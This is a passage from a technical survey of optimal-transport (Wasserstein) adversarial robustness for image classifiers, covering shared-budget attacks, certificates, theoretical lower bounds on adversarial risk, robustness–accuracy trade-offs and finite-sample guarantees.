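Much of the damage at order 2 comes from dividing the budget well. On the CIFAR-10 network, Bai and colleagues' attack left 46.71% accuracy. Le and colleagues collected that attack's images at the original budget and at four times that budget, refined them by halving, and used the linear programme to choose among them. This reduced accuracy to 31.42%, and their own search for nearby errors lowered it by another six points.

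At order ∞ there is no budget to divide. The search for nearby errors took 4 minutes and left accuracy at 58.54%, while AutoAttack took 104 minutes and lowered it to 55.54%. So the order-∞ column in the table uses AutoAttack, and part of the difference between columns could reflect how good the attacks are. For the CIFAR-10 network, that part can't be large unless AutoAttack missed a great many errors.

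### What attacks on single images miss

The extra errors at finite orders don't require much larger changes. The CIFAR-10 network gets 15.4% of the test images wrong without any attack, and the attack of order 2 causes errors on another 59.4%. The squared distances may average at most (8/255)² over the whole test set, so the root-mean-square distance for the images it moves is at most (8/√0.594)/255, or about 10.4/255. At order 1, the attack moves 71.7% of the images by an average of at most 11.2/255. A test with a limit of 8/255 per image counts every error that needs a larger change as a success for the defence, and many of these errors need a change only slightly over the limit.

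For this network, attacks on single images give a lower bound of 44.5% on the worst-case error rate at order 2, but the actual rate is at least 74.8%. Someone who claims that a network withstands a shared budget should therefore test it with a shared budget. A defender against poisoning that moves every image by at most 8/255 can ignore the columns for orders 1 and 2.

The choice of order can also change which network looks better. Le and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, and reported accuracy under the strongest attack they tried at each order. At order ∞, where each image has its own limit, the first network was slightly ahead, with 67.5% accuracy against 65.8%. At orders 2 and 1, where the images share a budget, it was clearly behind, with 34.7% against 40.8% at order 2 and 21.7% against 27.7% at order 1. These figures are only upper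 bounds on accuracy, so stronger attacks might reverse the rankings.

For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at order 1, the attacks produced distributions in the ball on which the networks get practically nothing right. The worst-case error rate is therefore about 100%, and no certificate at that radius can be informative.

### Estimating how much accuracy survives

Bai and colleagues also propose a fast estimate from the other side. They consider the share of accuracy retained, meaning accuracy under the worst attack divided by clean accuracy. Let A be the clean accuracy, A_ε the accuracy under the worst attack, and W the average loss on the images that the network gets wrong before any attack. Their lower value is

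A_ε / A ≥ (W − R_p(f, ε)) / (W − R_nat(f, P)), up to an error that shrinks faster than ε.

Here both risks use a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. Let C be the average loss on correctly classified images, and suppose an attack causes some of these images to be misclassified without lowering the average loss in either the correct or the misclassified group. Each image that changes group then raises the total loss by at least W − C, so the average loss rises by at least (A − A_ε)(W − C). Rearranging this inequality gives the formula.

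For example, a network might have 80% accuracy, with an average loss of 0.3 on the images it gets right and 2.3 on those it gets wrong. Its overall average loss is then 0.7. Suppose the worst-case loss is 0.9, a rise of 0.2. Since the average loss is 2.0 higher on wrong images than on right ones, this rise is enough to lower accuracy by only ten points. The formula gives the same result, with 1.4/1.6 = 87.5% of the original accuracy retained, or 70% accuracy.

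The assumption about the two groups is the weak step. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary may have a loss of 0.8 rather than 2.3. Newly misclassified images would then lower the average loss of the misclassified group, and a rise of 0.2 could be enough for 40 points instead of ten.

Bai and colleagues exclude this with a separation assumption. Under any attack in the ball, the group of images that the network classifies correctly must move by an amount that shrinks faster than ε, and so must the group it misclassifies. They also assume that the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant and that the network never becomes perfect or completely wrong. Taken literally, the separation assumption fails for almost any network, because an attacker can shift every correctly classified image by a small ε without changing any of the network's answers, which moves the whole group by exactly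 ε.

The guarantee also holds only as the radius tends to zero, where it means little for a finite test set. Once ε is smaller than the distance from every correctly classified image to its nearest error, no attack of order ∞ succeeds, and any value below 100% is a correct lower bound. For finite orders above 1, the share of images an attacker can turn into errors shrinks faster than ε, so the same is true. The theorem doesn't give the radius at which the guarantee stops, so support for using the estimate at realistic radii comes from experiments.

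For these experiments, Bai and colleagues approximated the worst-case loss in two ways, with the gradient estimate and with the loss after a single attack step, and kept the lower of the two values. The accuracy after the single step is an upper value. Computing both takes about half a second for 100 images on a ResNet-18, compared with nearly three minutes for AutoAttack. The table gives the results, as percentages of clean accuracy retained, for a CIFAR-10 network whose clean and AutoAttack accuracies match those of the ResNet-18 above. The strong attack takes 50 steps.

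| Order and radius | Lower value | Strong attack | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞, 2/255 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 94.6 |
| ∞, 4/255 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| 2, 1/510 | 88.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| 2, 1/255 | 82.4 | 96.1 | 97.6 |

At order ∞, over about 60 networks, the lower value was 0.7 to 3.5 points below the strong attack at a radius of 2/255, and 0.9 to 6.1 points below it at 4/255. At order 2 the gap varied much more, from 1.9 to 19.9 points at a radius of only 1/255. In the plots for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the two values are also close at order ∞, while the gap at order 2 depends on the network.

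These gaps may be misleading, because accuracy under the strong attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. In the later results at 8/255, accuracy under a shared-budget attack can be 20 points higher than under a better one.

At 8/255 and order ∞, the lower value isn't a valid lower bound for some networks, because it is higher than the share of accuracy that remained under AutoAttack. Cross-entropy under attack rises at an increasing rate as the radius grows, so a straight line drawn from radius zero underestimates it. Bai and colleagues suggest checking the result against a five-step attack and using the five-step value if the two differ much. At order 2, the extra steps narrow the gap considerably, because the single-step estimate tends to be too pessimistic there. But the attack can still fail to find the highest loss, so none of these numbers is a certificate.

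### When cross-entropy picks the wrong network

Converting loss into accuracy can also mislead when the worst-case loss is known exactly. In an earlier section's two-label example, the classifier with more worst-case errors had the lower worst-case cross-entropy. With ten labels, the mismatch can be much more blatant. Suppose classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 11% on every input and each of the nine others slightly less than 10%, so it is always right but has a cross-entropy of 2.21. Classifier B gives the correct label 45% and one wrong label 55%, so it is always wrong, yet its cross-entropy is only 0.80. If perturbing the input changes neither classifier's probabilities, B has the lower worst-case cross-entropy at every radius and every order.

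Le and colleagues prove that a reversal this extreme is possible whenever the loss meets one condition. For some label, the wrong answer with the lowest loss must have a higher loss than the most confident right answer, but no higher than the least confident right answer. With K labels, the cross-entropy of right answers ranges from 0 up to log K, and that of wrong answers starts at log 2. For ten labels, these ranges overlap between 0.69 and 2.30. For two labels, they meet only at 0.69, so a reversal requires B to be very confident on part of the data. The hinge loss and the difference of logits ratio also meet the condition.

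With such a loss, a classifier whose worst-case error is arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one whose worst-case error is 0. The proof for finite p uses a single data point. The high-error classifier is confidently right everywhere except at one spot, at a distance of ε/λ^(1/p) from the data point, where the attacker's budget is just enough to move a share λ of the mass. With λ = 0.9, the worst-case error is 90%, but the remaining 10% of the mass keeps the average loss low.

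Such classifiers are artificial, so Le and colleagues also tested trained ones. They compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks, estimating worst-case error and worst-case cross-entropy from the same attacked images. One of the eight was more accurate than the ResNet-18 under attack but had higher cross-entropy, and this held at orders 1, 2 and ∞.

For each of the eight pairs, they also found an unaltered test image that one network misclassified with a lower cross-entropy than the other network had when classifying it correctly. On a dataset containing only that image, the estimated worst-case error is 100% for the first network and 0% for the second, even though the first has the lower cross-entropy. They chose these images to show the problem, so the images aren't evidence of how often it occurs. The comparison on the full test set is better evidence of that, and it showed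 a clear reversal for one network out of eight.

The same overlap weakens attacks. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy may choose an input with a loss of 2.2 that the network still classifies correctly, and miss a nearby input with a loss of 0.7 that it misclassifies. Le and colleagues therefore use smooth scores only to search for errors, and count errors when they divide the budget.

### A polygon in two dimensions

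Bounds can come within a factor of two of the damage when the predictor is simple enough. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use a short argument to turn adversarial risk into a bound for order 1. If a plan moves mass by ε on average, then by Markov's inequality at most a share ε/t of the mass moves farther than t. The Lévy–Prokhorov bound for a replaced share of ε/t then gives, for every distance t,

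R_1(f, ε) ≤ R_adv,t(f, P) + ε/t,

when the loss counts errors. A larger t raises the first term and lowers the second, so one tries several values and keeps the best.

The example uses 500 points drawn at random from a disk of radius 1. The predictor is the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points, and it makes an error whenever a new point falls outside. The learner bounds the adversarial risk without using the fact that the points come from a disk. It uses the number of sample points within t of the polygon's edge, with a margin for sampling error.

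For a Wasserstein radius of ε = 0.001, the best of 30 values of t was 0.023, which gave a bound of 0.2088. About 0.04 of this is ε/t, and the rest is the bound on adversarial risk. Campi and colleagues then attacked the polygon by moving the outermost ring of the disk's mass to the rim. This gave an error rate of only 0.0719, because much of that mass already lay outside the polygon. Moving mass from just inside the polygon's edge to just outside it gave an error rate of 0.1178.

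The better attack follows the greedy rule from the knapsack problem almost exactly, so 0.1178 is probably close to the true worst case for this polygon. Most of the remaining gap therefore comes from the bound, which has to hold with 99.9% confidence for any distribution the points might have come from. In a second run with 2,000 points and a radius of 0.0001, the bound was 0.0662 and the attack's damage was 0.0374, so the bound was again about 1.8 times the damage.

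### Which radii a deep network's certificate can cover

The inequality with ε/t also holds for neural networks, and similar reasoning gives (ε/t)^p for other finite orders p. The polygon is an easy case because the distance from a point to its edge is simple to calculate. For a deep network, a method would have to prove that a share s of the images keep their correct labels under every change of up to t. The bound would then be 1 − s + (ε/t)^p, which is below 100% only when the radius ε is smaller than s^(1/p) × t.

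For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, we generously assume that someone had proved AutoAttack's result, so that 55.54% of the images are safe at 8/255. The bound would then be informative for radii below about 4.4/255 at order 1 and below about 6/255 at order 2. The table compares the bound with the shared-budget attacks at order 2.

| Radius | Error rate reached by attacks | Bound under the generous assumption |
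|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 26.1% | 50.7% |
| 4/255 | 35.3% | 69.5% |
| 8/255 | 74.8% | none below 100% |

The bound is about twice the damage at the two smaller radii, much as it is for the polygon, but here nobody has supplied the proof that the bound relies on.

Lipschitz certificates need no such proof but usually cover much smaller radii. Of the two small CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section, the ordinary one had a Lipschitz bound of 7,619 and the one trained to have a small constant had a bound of 15.2. Both get about 55% of images wrong, so their cross-entropy is at least 0.38 and can rise by at most 0.31 before the bound on the error rate reaches 100%. Dividing 0.31 by the Lipschitz bounds gives a largest useful radius of roughly 0.00004 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the other. Their losses are probably so far above 0.38 that neither network has a useful certificate at any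 radius.

Attacks also limit how low any future certificate can be. An attacker of order 1 with an eighth of the budget can move an eighth of each image's mass as in the full attack and leave the rest in place. The ResNet-18 has an error rate of 15.4% on unperturbed images and 87.1% under the full attack at 8/255, so the weaker attack gives an error rate of at least 15.4% + 71.7%/8 = 24.4% at 1/255. Any valid certificate of order 1 for this network must therefore be at least 24.4% at 1/255 and at least 87.1% at 8/255, which is close to the 90% error rate of guessing among ten classes.

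## How low can adversarial risk go, and what does that cost in natural risk?

Attacks and certificates describe one trained network at a time. When the loss counts errors, optimal transport also gives a limit that no classifier of any kind can beat. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived it for two equally common classes, and Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof:

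lowest adversarial risk = ½ (1 − U_ε).

U_ε is the optimal transport cost of moving the inputs of one class onto those of the other, where the cost is 1 for a move longer than 2ε and 0 otherwise. This transport plan pairs inputs from different classes, whereas the plans in earlier sections kept every label fixed.

### Pairs that an attacker can merge

Suppose a cat and a dog are at most 2ε apart. The point halfway between them is within ε of both, so an attacker can move either one there. Whatever label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two. If we can form k such pairs without using any example twice, every classifier makes at least k errors under attack. These pairs are the zero-cost moves in the transport plan, and they cover a share 1 − U_ε of each class. The classifier gets at least one example in each pair wrong, which gives the factor ½.

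For a finite dataset, some classifier reaches this limit. This follows from the König–Egerváry theorem in graph theory, which shows that the largest possible number of separate conflicting pairs equals the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves no conflicting pair. Suppose a dataset has three cats and three dogs, with one cat within 2ε of all three dogs and the other two cats far from every dog. Four of the six examples are in conflict, but every conflicting pair includes the same cat, so there is only one separate pair. A classifier that gets that cat wrong can get the other five examples right under any attack, so the lowest adversarial risk is 1/6.

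In their later comparison of definitions, Pydi and Jog extended the formula to classes of unequal size.

### Two normal distributions

Suppose the positive class is normally distributed with mean 1 and the negative class with mean −1, both with variance 1. The classifier sign(x) has the lowest natural risk, P(N > 1) = 15.9% for a standard normal N.

With ε = 0.5, a free move can cover a distance of up to 1. Shifting the negative class by 1 gives it a mean of 0, and it then shares 61.7% of its mass with the positive class. So U_ε is at most 38.3%, and the lowest adversarial risk is at least ½ × 61.7% = 30.9%. The classifier sign(x) attains this bound, since its adversarial risk is P(N > 0.5) = 30.9%. In general, Pydi and Jog show that for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means 2m apart, the lowest adversarial risk is P(N > (m − ε)/σ) for ε < m and 50% for ε ≥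 m.

They also derive a simpler limit, ½(1 − (W_p/2ε)^p), from the ordinary Wasserstein distance W_p between the classes, but warn that it is often too loose. Here W_p is 2 for every p, so this limit is negative at ε = 0.5.

Suppose the attacker acts before training and uses a budget of 0.5 to move every positive example down and every negative example up by 0.5. The class means in D̂ are then ±0.5. A defender with the same budget has to allow for both classes moving another 0.5, which would bring both means to 0. The lowest adversarial risk on D̂ is therefore 50%, and this is the best guarantee anyone can get from the perturbed data, even though sign(x) still errs on only 15.9% of the clean data.

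No other method could improve this guarantee, as with the two swapped points in an earlier section. In one of the distributions within 0.5 of D̂, the classes are identically distributed, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

### When the most robust classifier is less accurate

In this example, sign(x) minimises both natural and adversarial risk for budgets below 1. Above 1, minimising adversarial risk abruptly raises natural risk. At ε = 1.05, replacing sign(x) with a constant answer lowers adversarial risk from 52% to 50% but raises natural risk from 15.9% to 50%.

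The cost is more gradual when the classes differ in spread. Pydi and Jog also solve the case of two normal distributions with different variances. Let both means be 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for the "wide" class and 1 for the "narrow" one. Their formulas give:

| Classifier | Answers "narrow" between | Natural risk | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | −1.36 and 1.36 | 33.9% | 51.9% |
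| Best against ε = 0.5 | −2.35 and 2.35 | 38.9% | 45.5% |

Many examples from the narrow class lie just inside the first boundary, close enough for the attacker to push them across it. The robust classifier moves the boundary outwards to protect them, so it misclassifies more of the wide class.

Small budgets raise natural risk very little here. For ε = 0.05, the best boundary moves by 0.08, which adds about 0.06 percentage points to natural risk. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a general result of this kind for two classes in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. If the learner may choose any classifier, the distance between the most robust one and the best natural one is at most of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the best natural classifier is. They contrast this with earlier work that found robustness and accuracy incompatible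 but considered only simple families of classifiers.

Order-of-magnitude results leave out constants, which can be large when there are many features. One example is the Gaussian model of Tao and colleagues with one strong feature of mean 1, 10,000 weak features of mean 0.01, and noise of standard deviation 1. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that linear classifiers are optimal for such data. An attacker who can change every feature by ε can erase all features whose mean is at most ε and reduce the means of the others by ε. With ε = 0.01, only the strong feature is left, with a mean of 0.99, so no classifier can have an adversarial risk below 16.1%. A classifier that uses only this feature achieves this minimum and has a natural risk of 15.9%. The best classifier for clean data has a natural risk of 7.9% but an adversarial risk of 24.2%. Minimizing adversarial risk at ε = 0.01 therefore turns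 the best decision boundary by 45 degrees and doubles the natural risk.

Bhagoji and colleagues trace this conflict to a mismatch between the distance used to measure attacks and the shape of the noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the distance is Euclidean, the same linear classifier is best at every attack budget up to the point where the classes become indistinguishable.

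### Limits on image datasets

Calculating U_ε for a finite dataset with two classes of equal size means finding the best pairing of images from one class with images from the other, which standard software can do for thousands of images. Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-10, the lower limit on adversarial risk stayed at 0 up to a budget of about 0.2, measured by the largest pixel change, which is more than six times the usual 8/255. Pydi and Jog found a limit of 0 at 40/255 for classes 3 and 5 (cats and dogs), and very similar results for other pairs of classes.

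The limits are so low because an attacker can make two images identical only if none of their pixel values differ by more than 2ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a larger difference in any one of them prevents this. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the limit for two classes is 50%.

The calculation is harder with more than two classes. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, assign each example a probability of being classified correctly under attack. If examples from different classes can all be perturbed to the same point, their probabilities can sum to at most 1. A linear programme then finds the highest average probability that these constraints allow.

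Suppose there are three equally likely examples, one from each class, and the attacker can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels at each such point is wrong half the time. A classifier that always gives the same label at a given point can classify only one of the three examples correctly under attack, so its error rate is 2/3. With two classes, choosing labels at random never does better than the best fixed choice.

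Large groups make the linear programme slow, but they seem to matter little at moderate budgets. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) used 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the lower bound on adversarial risk was below about 30%, it was nearly the same with pairs alone as with groups of up to three. Leaving out larger groups can only lower the bound, so it remains valid. The bound's highest possible value depends on the number of classes. It is 75% for the four equally common classes in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022), because always predicting the same class is right for a quarter of the data.

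Trained networks are far above these limits. Dai and colleagues used a form of adversarial training, with perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, to train a network to recognise planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. Its adversarial error was about 60% at a budget where the limit was close to 0, and larger networks reduced the error only slightly. The gap was much wider than earlier work had found for two classes. Dai and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the best achievable error for the full ten-class training sets. At small budgets, this was close to the lower bound, so approximations in the calculation don't explain the gap. Networks with certificates did no better. The best one on a public leaderboard had a certified CIFAR-10 error of 60% at a Euclidean budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, although the limit was 0 at both budgets.

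### How much of the error is avoidable

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that a large CIFAR-10 network from 2020 is 91.10% accurate on clean images and 65.87% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its adversarial error is therefore at least 34.1%. If the limit for these images is 0, as it was for the pairs of classes above, all of this error is avoidable in principle.

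A classifier can reach a limit of 0 in principle just by storing every image in the dataset and giving each input the label of the nearest one. The limit therefore doesn't show whether any classifier can do as well on photographs it has never seen. The true distribution may include cats that look more like dogs than any in the sample do.

Pydi and Jog tried to allow for this by replacing each image with a cloud of normally distributed noise around it. With a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes, the CIFAR-10 limit at a Euclidean budget of 3 rose from 0 to 25%. Much of that 25% comes from the noise. Two clouds centered the average distance apart are separated by two standard deviations, like the two normal distributions above, so the best classifier would confuse them 15.9% of the time even without an attacker.

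Poisoning doesn't rule out a perfect guarantee on these training photographs. The limit for cats and dogs is 0 at 40/255, so every cat in that dataset differs from every dog by more than 80/255 in some pixel value. A poison of 8/255 can bring them closer by at most 16/255. That leaves them more than 64/255 apart, and a defender with a budget of 8/255 needs a gap of only 16/255. Some classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of 0 on the poisoned images, and by Theorem 1 it makes no errors on the originals. The bounds near 50% come from the networks that people know how to train. The normal distributions behaved differently because their classes overlap.

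### Trade-off curves for a shared budget

When the attacker's budget is an average over the data, linear regression allows an exact description of the trade-off. For squared error, order 2 and Euclidean distance, *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* proves that a linear model with weights θ has a worst-case risk of

( √R_nat + ε‖θ‖₂ )²,

where ‖θ‖₂ is the length of the weight vector. Moving an input by t can increase the size of its error by t‖θ‖₂. The attacker does best by moving each input in proportion to its existing error, which raises the root-mean-square error by exactly ε‖θ‖₂. Large weights help the model fit the data, but they also give the attacker more leverage.

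To find the best compromises, one minimises λR_nat plus the worst-case risk for every λ ≥ 0. Suppose y = 2x + noise, where x and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts θx. With ε = 0.5, three points on the curve are:

| Weight θ | Natural risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.7 | 1.09 | 3.59 |
| 1.42 | 1.33 | 3.48 |

The first step down the table is worthwhile because it lowers adversarial risk by 0.41 and raises natural risk by only 0.09. The second step lowers adversarial risk by just 0.11 more and raises natural risk by another 0.24. Weights below 1.42 increase both risks.

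The same paper draws such curves for linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes, with a loss that counts errors. The trade-off vanishes in this setting if the attacker's distance is Euclidean. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, this happens because the points' distances to the boundary have the same spread for every linear boundary through the midpoint between the class means. The boundary farthest from the class means is therefore best with or without an attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues' analysis implies that unequal noise can restore the trade-off when the attacker has a separate budget for each input.

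### Robust regression as a penalty on the weights

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* extends the regression formula to every order from 2 to ∞. For n examples with errors r_i, the worst-case risk is

max of (1/n) Σ ( |r_i| + t_i‖θ‖\_\* )² over all t_i ≥ 0 whose p-th powers average at most ε^p.

Here ‖θ‖\_\* is the dual norm, the most a prediction can change per unit of distance. The formula describes adversarial training in which the attacker divides a total budget among the examples, giving each its own budget t_i. For order ∞, each t_i equals ε, which is ordinary adversarial training. For order 2, the maximum is (√R_nat + ε‖θ‖\_\*)², as before, with R_nat averaged over the sample.

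If two examples have errors of 0 and 2, and ε and ‖θ‖\_\* are both 1, the natural risk is 2. An order-∞ attack raises the risk to (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. An order-2 attack uses the whole perturbation budget on the second example and raises the risk to 5.83.

Minimising the order-2 risk is the same as minimising the root-mean-square error plus ε‖θ‖\_\*, a penalty on the size of the weights. When distance is the largest change to any input feature, ‖θ‖\_\* is the sum of the absolute weights, and this becomes the square-root Lasso, which statisticians already used for other reasons. Adversarial training and the square-root Lasso are therefore at opposite ends of the same family of methods.

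The radius sets the strength of the penalty. If there are more weights than examples, a small enough radius gives the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. A large enough radius makes all the weights zero. In the example with y = 2x + noise, the weight becomes zero at order 2 once ε reaches about 0.89.

Between these extremes, the paper bounds how far the fitted predictions are from the true line at the sampled inputs. For order 2, the average squared distance is at most

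6sε‖θ₀‖\_\* + 2ε²‖θ₀‖\_\*²,

where θ₀ are the true weights and s is the root-mean-square noise. The bound requires ε to exceed a threshold, but for a given shape of the noise this threshold is the same however strong the noise is. The learner can therefore choose the radius without knowing the noise level. When the noise is normal and the inputs are bounded, a radius that shrinks like 1/√n is large enough, so this part of the cost of robustness shrinks at the same rate. If only a few of the true weights differ from zero and the inputs meet a further condition, the error falls like 1/n.

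## What do the bounds say about new samples and shifted data?

A learner usually centres the Wasserstein ball on a training sample P_n of n examples, but wants low risk on the data that the classifier will meet in use. Let D′ be the distribution of those data and D the population that the sample came from. By the triangle inequality,

W_p(P_n, D′) ≤ W_p(P_n, D) + W_p(D, D′).

The first distance on the right comes from sampling, and the second from the shift between training and deployment. If the radius is at least their sum, D′ is in the ball, and the worst-case risk over the ball bounds the natural risk on D′ from above. Collecting more data shrinks the sampling distance but not the shift. For images, the sampling distance alone is too large for a useful bound, so the better guarantees don't require the ball to contain the population distribution.

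### Covering the population

Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube evenly, with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The points within t of one example fill a cube of side 2t at most, so at most a share n(2t)^d of the population lies within t of any example. The rest has to travel farther than t, which gives

W_1(P_n, D) ≥ t (1 − n(2t)^d).

To come within t of most of the population, a sample therefore needs around (1/2t)^d examples, so the distance is of order n^(−1/d). *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) uses a similar counting argument for any distribution with a density. The lower bound holds for every set of n points, so no choice of examples can beat it. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) cites a matching upper bound by Dudley for more than two dimensions. By contrast,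 the mean squared error of an ordinary average falls like 1/n in any number of dimensions, as *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) points out.

If CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, were spread evenly over the unit cube, 99% of the population would be farther than 0.4975 from every image in a sample of 50,000. The W_1 distance between the sample and the population would then be at least 0.49, more than 15 times the usual attack budget of 8/255. Halving that distance would take about 10^925 times as many images. The slow convergence rate causes this, since the constants in the bounds from *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) stay finite as the dimension grows.

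Real images occupy a much smaller set. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, quote estimates of about 13 intrinsic dimensions for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. The lower dimension greatly reduces the amount of data needed, but with 26 dimensions, halving the distance still takes about 67 million times as much data.

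### Why a radius near 1/√n can be enough

The ball only has to contain some distribution, not necessarily D, on which the classifier does at least as badly as it does on D.

If a classifier is chosen without looking at the sample, its average loss on the sample typically differs from its risk on D by about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the loss. For a Wasserstein ball of order 2 and small radius ε, the worst-case risk exceeds the average loss by about εg, where g is the root-mean-square slope of the loss at the examples. A radius of 2s/(g√n) therefore gives a margin of two standard errors. With s = 1, g = 2 and n = 10,000, the radius is 0.01, regardless of the number of dimensions.

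This argument is too simple for a trained classifier, because training uses the sample to choose the classifier. The bound therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once, and a richer class needs a larger radius. A loss that is nearly flat around the data is also a problem, because g is then close to 0 and a small ball adds almost nothing to the average loss. Many of the assumptions in the published theorems address these two difficulties.

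*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) proved the first such result for general losses and finite samples. For Wasserstein orders from 1 to 2 and a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the risk on D is at most the worst-case risk plus a remainder of order 1/n, with high probability for all candidates at once. The loss must have a bounded slope for order 1, or a gradient that changes at a bounded rate for order 2, and the population must satisfy a condition that keeps sample averages close to their expected values.

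*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removed the remainder for order 2. The data must lie in a bounded convex set, and the losses must be twice differentiable, with bounded derivatives that don't change too fast. The mean squared slope must also stay above some positive number for every candidate, which rules out flat losses. The radius can then range from a constant times 1/√n up to about half of a critical radius. The critical radius measures how far the data lie from the inputs where the loss is highest, for the candidate with the shortest such distance. Beyond it, the attacker can move all the data to those inputs, and the worst-case risk for that candidate is the largest possible loss.

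These assumptions exclude ReLU networks. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* covers them, because it requires only a continuous loss, a continuous transport cost, bounded data and a class of losses that is not too rich. Richness is measured by Dudley's entropy, which adds up how many different losses one can tell apart at each level of precision. The guarantees don't cover the label-preserving cost, which is infinite when the label changes, or the count of errors, which is a discontinuous loss.

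The radius in this theorem limits the average cost. At order 1, cost is distance, and the required radius scales as 1/√n. At order 2, cost is squared distance, so a cost that scales as 1/√n corresponds to a distance that scales as n^(−1/4). For 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, the distance is 0.0045 at order 1 and 0.067 at order 2.

The theorem requires a radius above α/√n, and α is large. If the largest loss, the entropy and a third constant related to the slope of the losses all equal 1, the theorem's formula gives an α of about 293 at 95% confidence. With 50,000 images, the radius at order 1 would then have to exceed 1.3, although no two images with the same label are more than 1 apart in pixel distance. Reducing the radius to 8/255 would take about 87 million images. In linear models the entropy grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a network with millions of weights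 would presumably need far more images. "Dimension-free" describes how the radius shrinks as the sample grows, so a dimension-free bound can still require a radius too large to be useful at any realistic sample size.

### Setting examples aside

A learner can avoid most of this by measuring the worst case on examples not used in training. If the classifier is fixed and each input has its own perturbation budget, the adversarial loss on each held-out example is between 0 and 1 when we count errors, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, applies directly. With 10,000 held-out examples, the adversarial risk on D is at most 1.9 percentage points above the measured value, with 99.9% confidence. This margin accounts for sampling error, so the radius doesn't have to.

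This requires the exact adversarial loss or an upper bound on it, and attacks give neither. The margin also has to grow if the learner compares many classifiers on the same held-out examples. A held-out test can only evaluate a finished classifier, so theorems that cover all candidates at once are still needed to explain why minimising the worst-case risk on the training sample should produce a good one.

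### Results from 2026

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, compare the lowest worst-case risk that a learner can reach around the sample with the lowest one around the population, at the same fixed radius. For a loss between 0 and β, the chance that one exceeds the other by more than 2C_n + t is at most

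exp(−2t²n/β²).

C_n measures the complexity of the class and shrinks towards 0 under suitable conditions. With β = 1, n = 50,000 and t = 0.01, the probability is below 0.005%. The best classifier for the sample is also nearly the best for the population.

Each ball here has its own centre, so the theorem doesn't require transporting the sample onto the population. The transport cost of changing a label can therefore be infinite, even though the class proportions in the sample differ slightly from those in D. The theorem also covers costs that are zero up to a fixed distance and then grow, like the steep cost that Bui and colleagues used in training. A second theorem, for classification, lets the attacker both move examples and give extra weight to the most troublesome ones.

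Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach when the attacker incurs a transport cost and can't change the class proportions. They prove two central limit theorems, which describe the approximately normal fluctuations of this minimum from sample to sample. The first describes fluctuations around the average over repeated samples. That average is generally below the population minimum, because a classifier fitted to each sample does at least as well on it as the population's best classifier would. A narrow error bar based on this theorem could therefore be centred on the wrong value. The limits of 0 for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes may be too low for this reason. The second theorem describes fluctuations around the population value, but only after smoothing, which slightly changes the problem.

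### Robust overfitting

In practice, adversarial training fits the sample too closely. After a certain point, further training lowers accuracy under attack on test images. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and it typically begins soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, the size of the training steps.

Liu, Wang and colleagues found that training against a shared budget has the same problem. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, then attacked the test images with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

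| Training method | Clean images | Under attack, best point in training | Under attack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| Bui and colleagues, learned price | 83.9 | 53.2 | 46.6 |
| Bennouna and colleagues | 84.0 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 83.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 |

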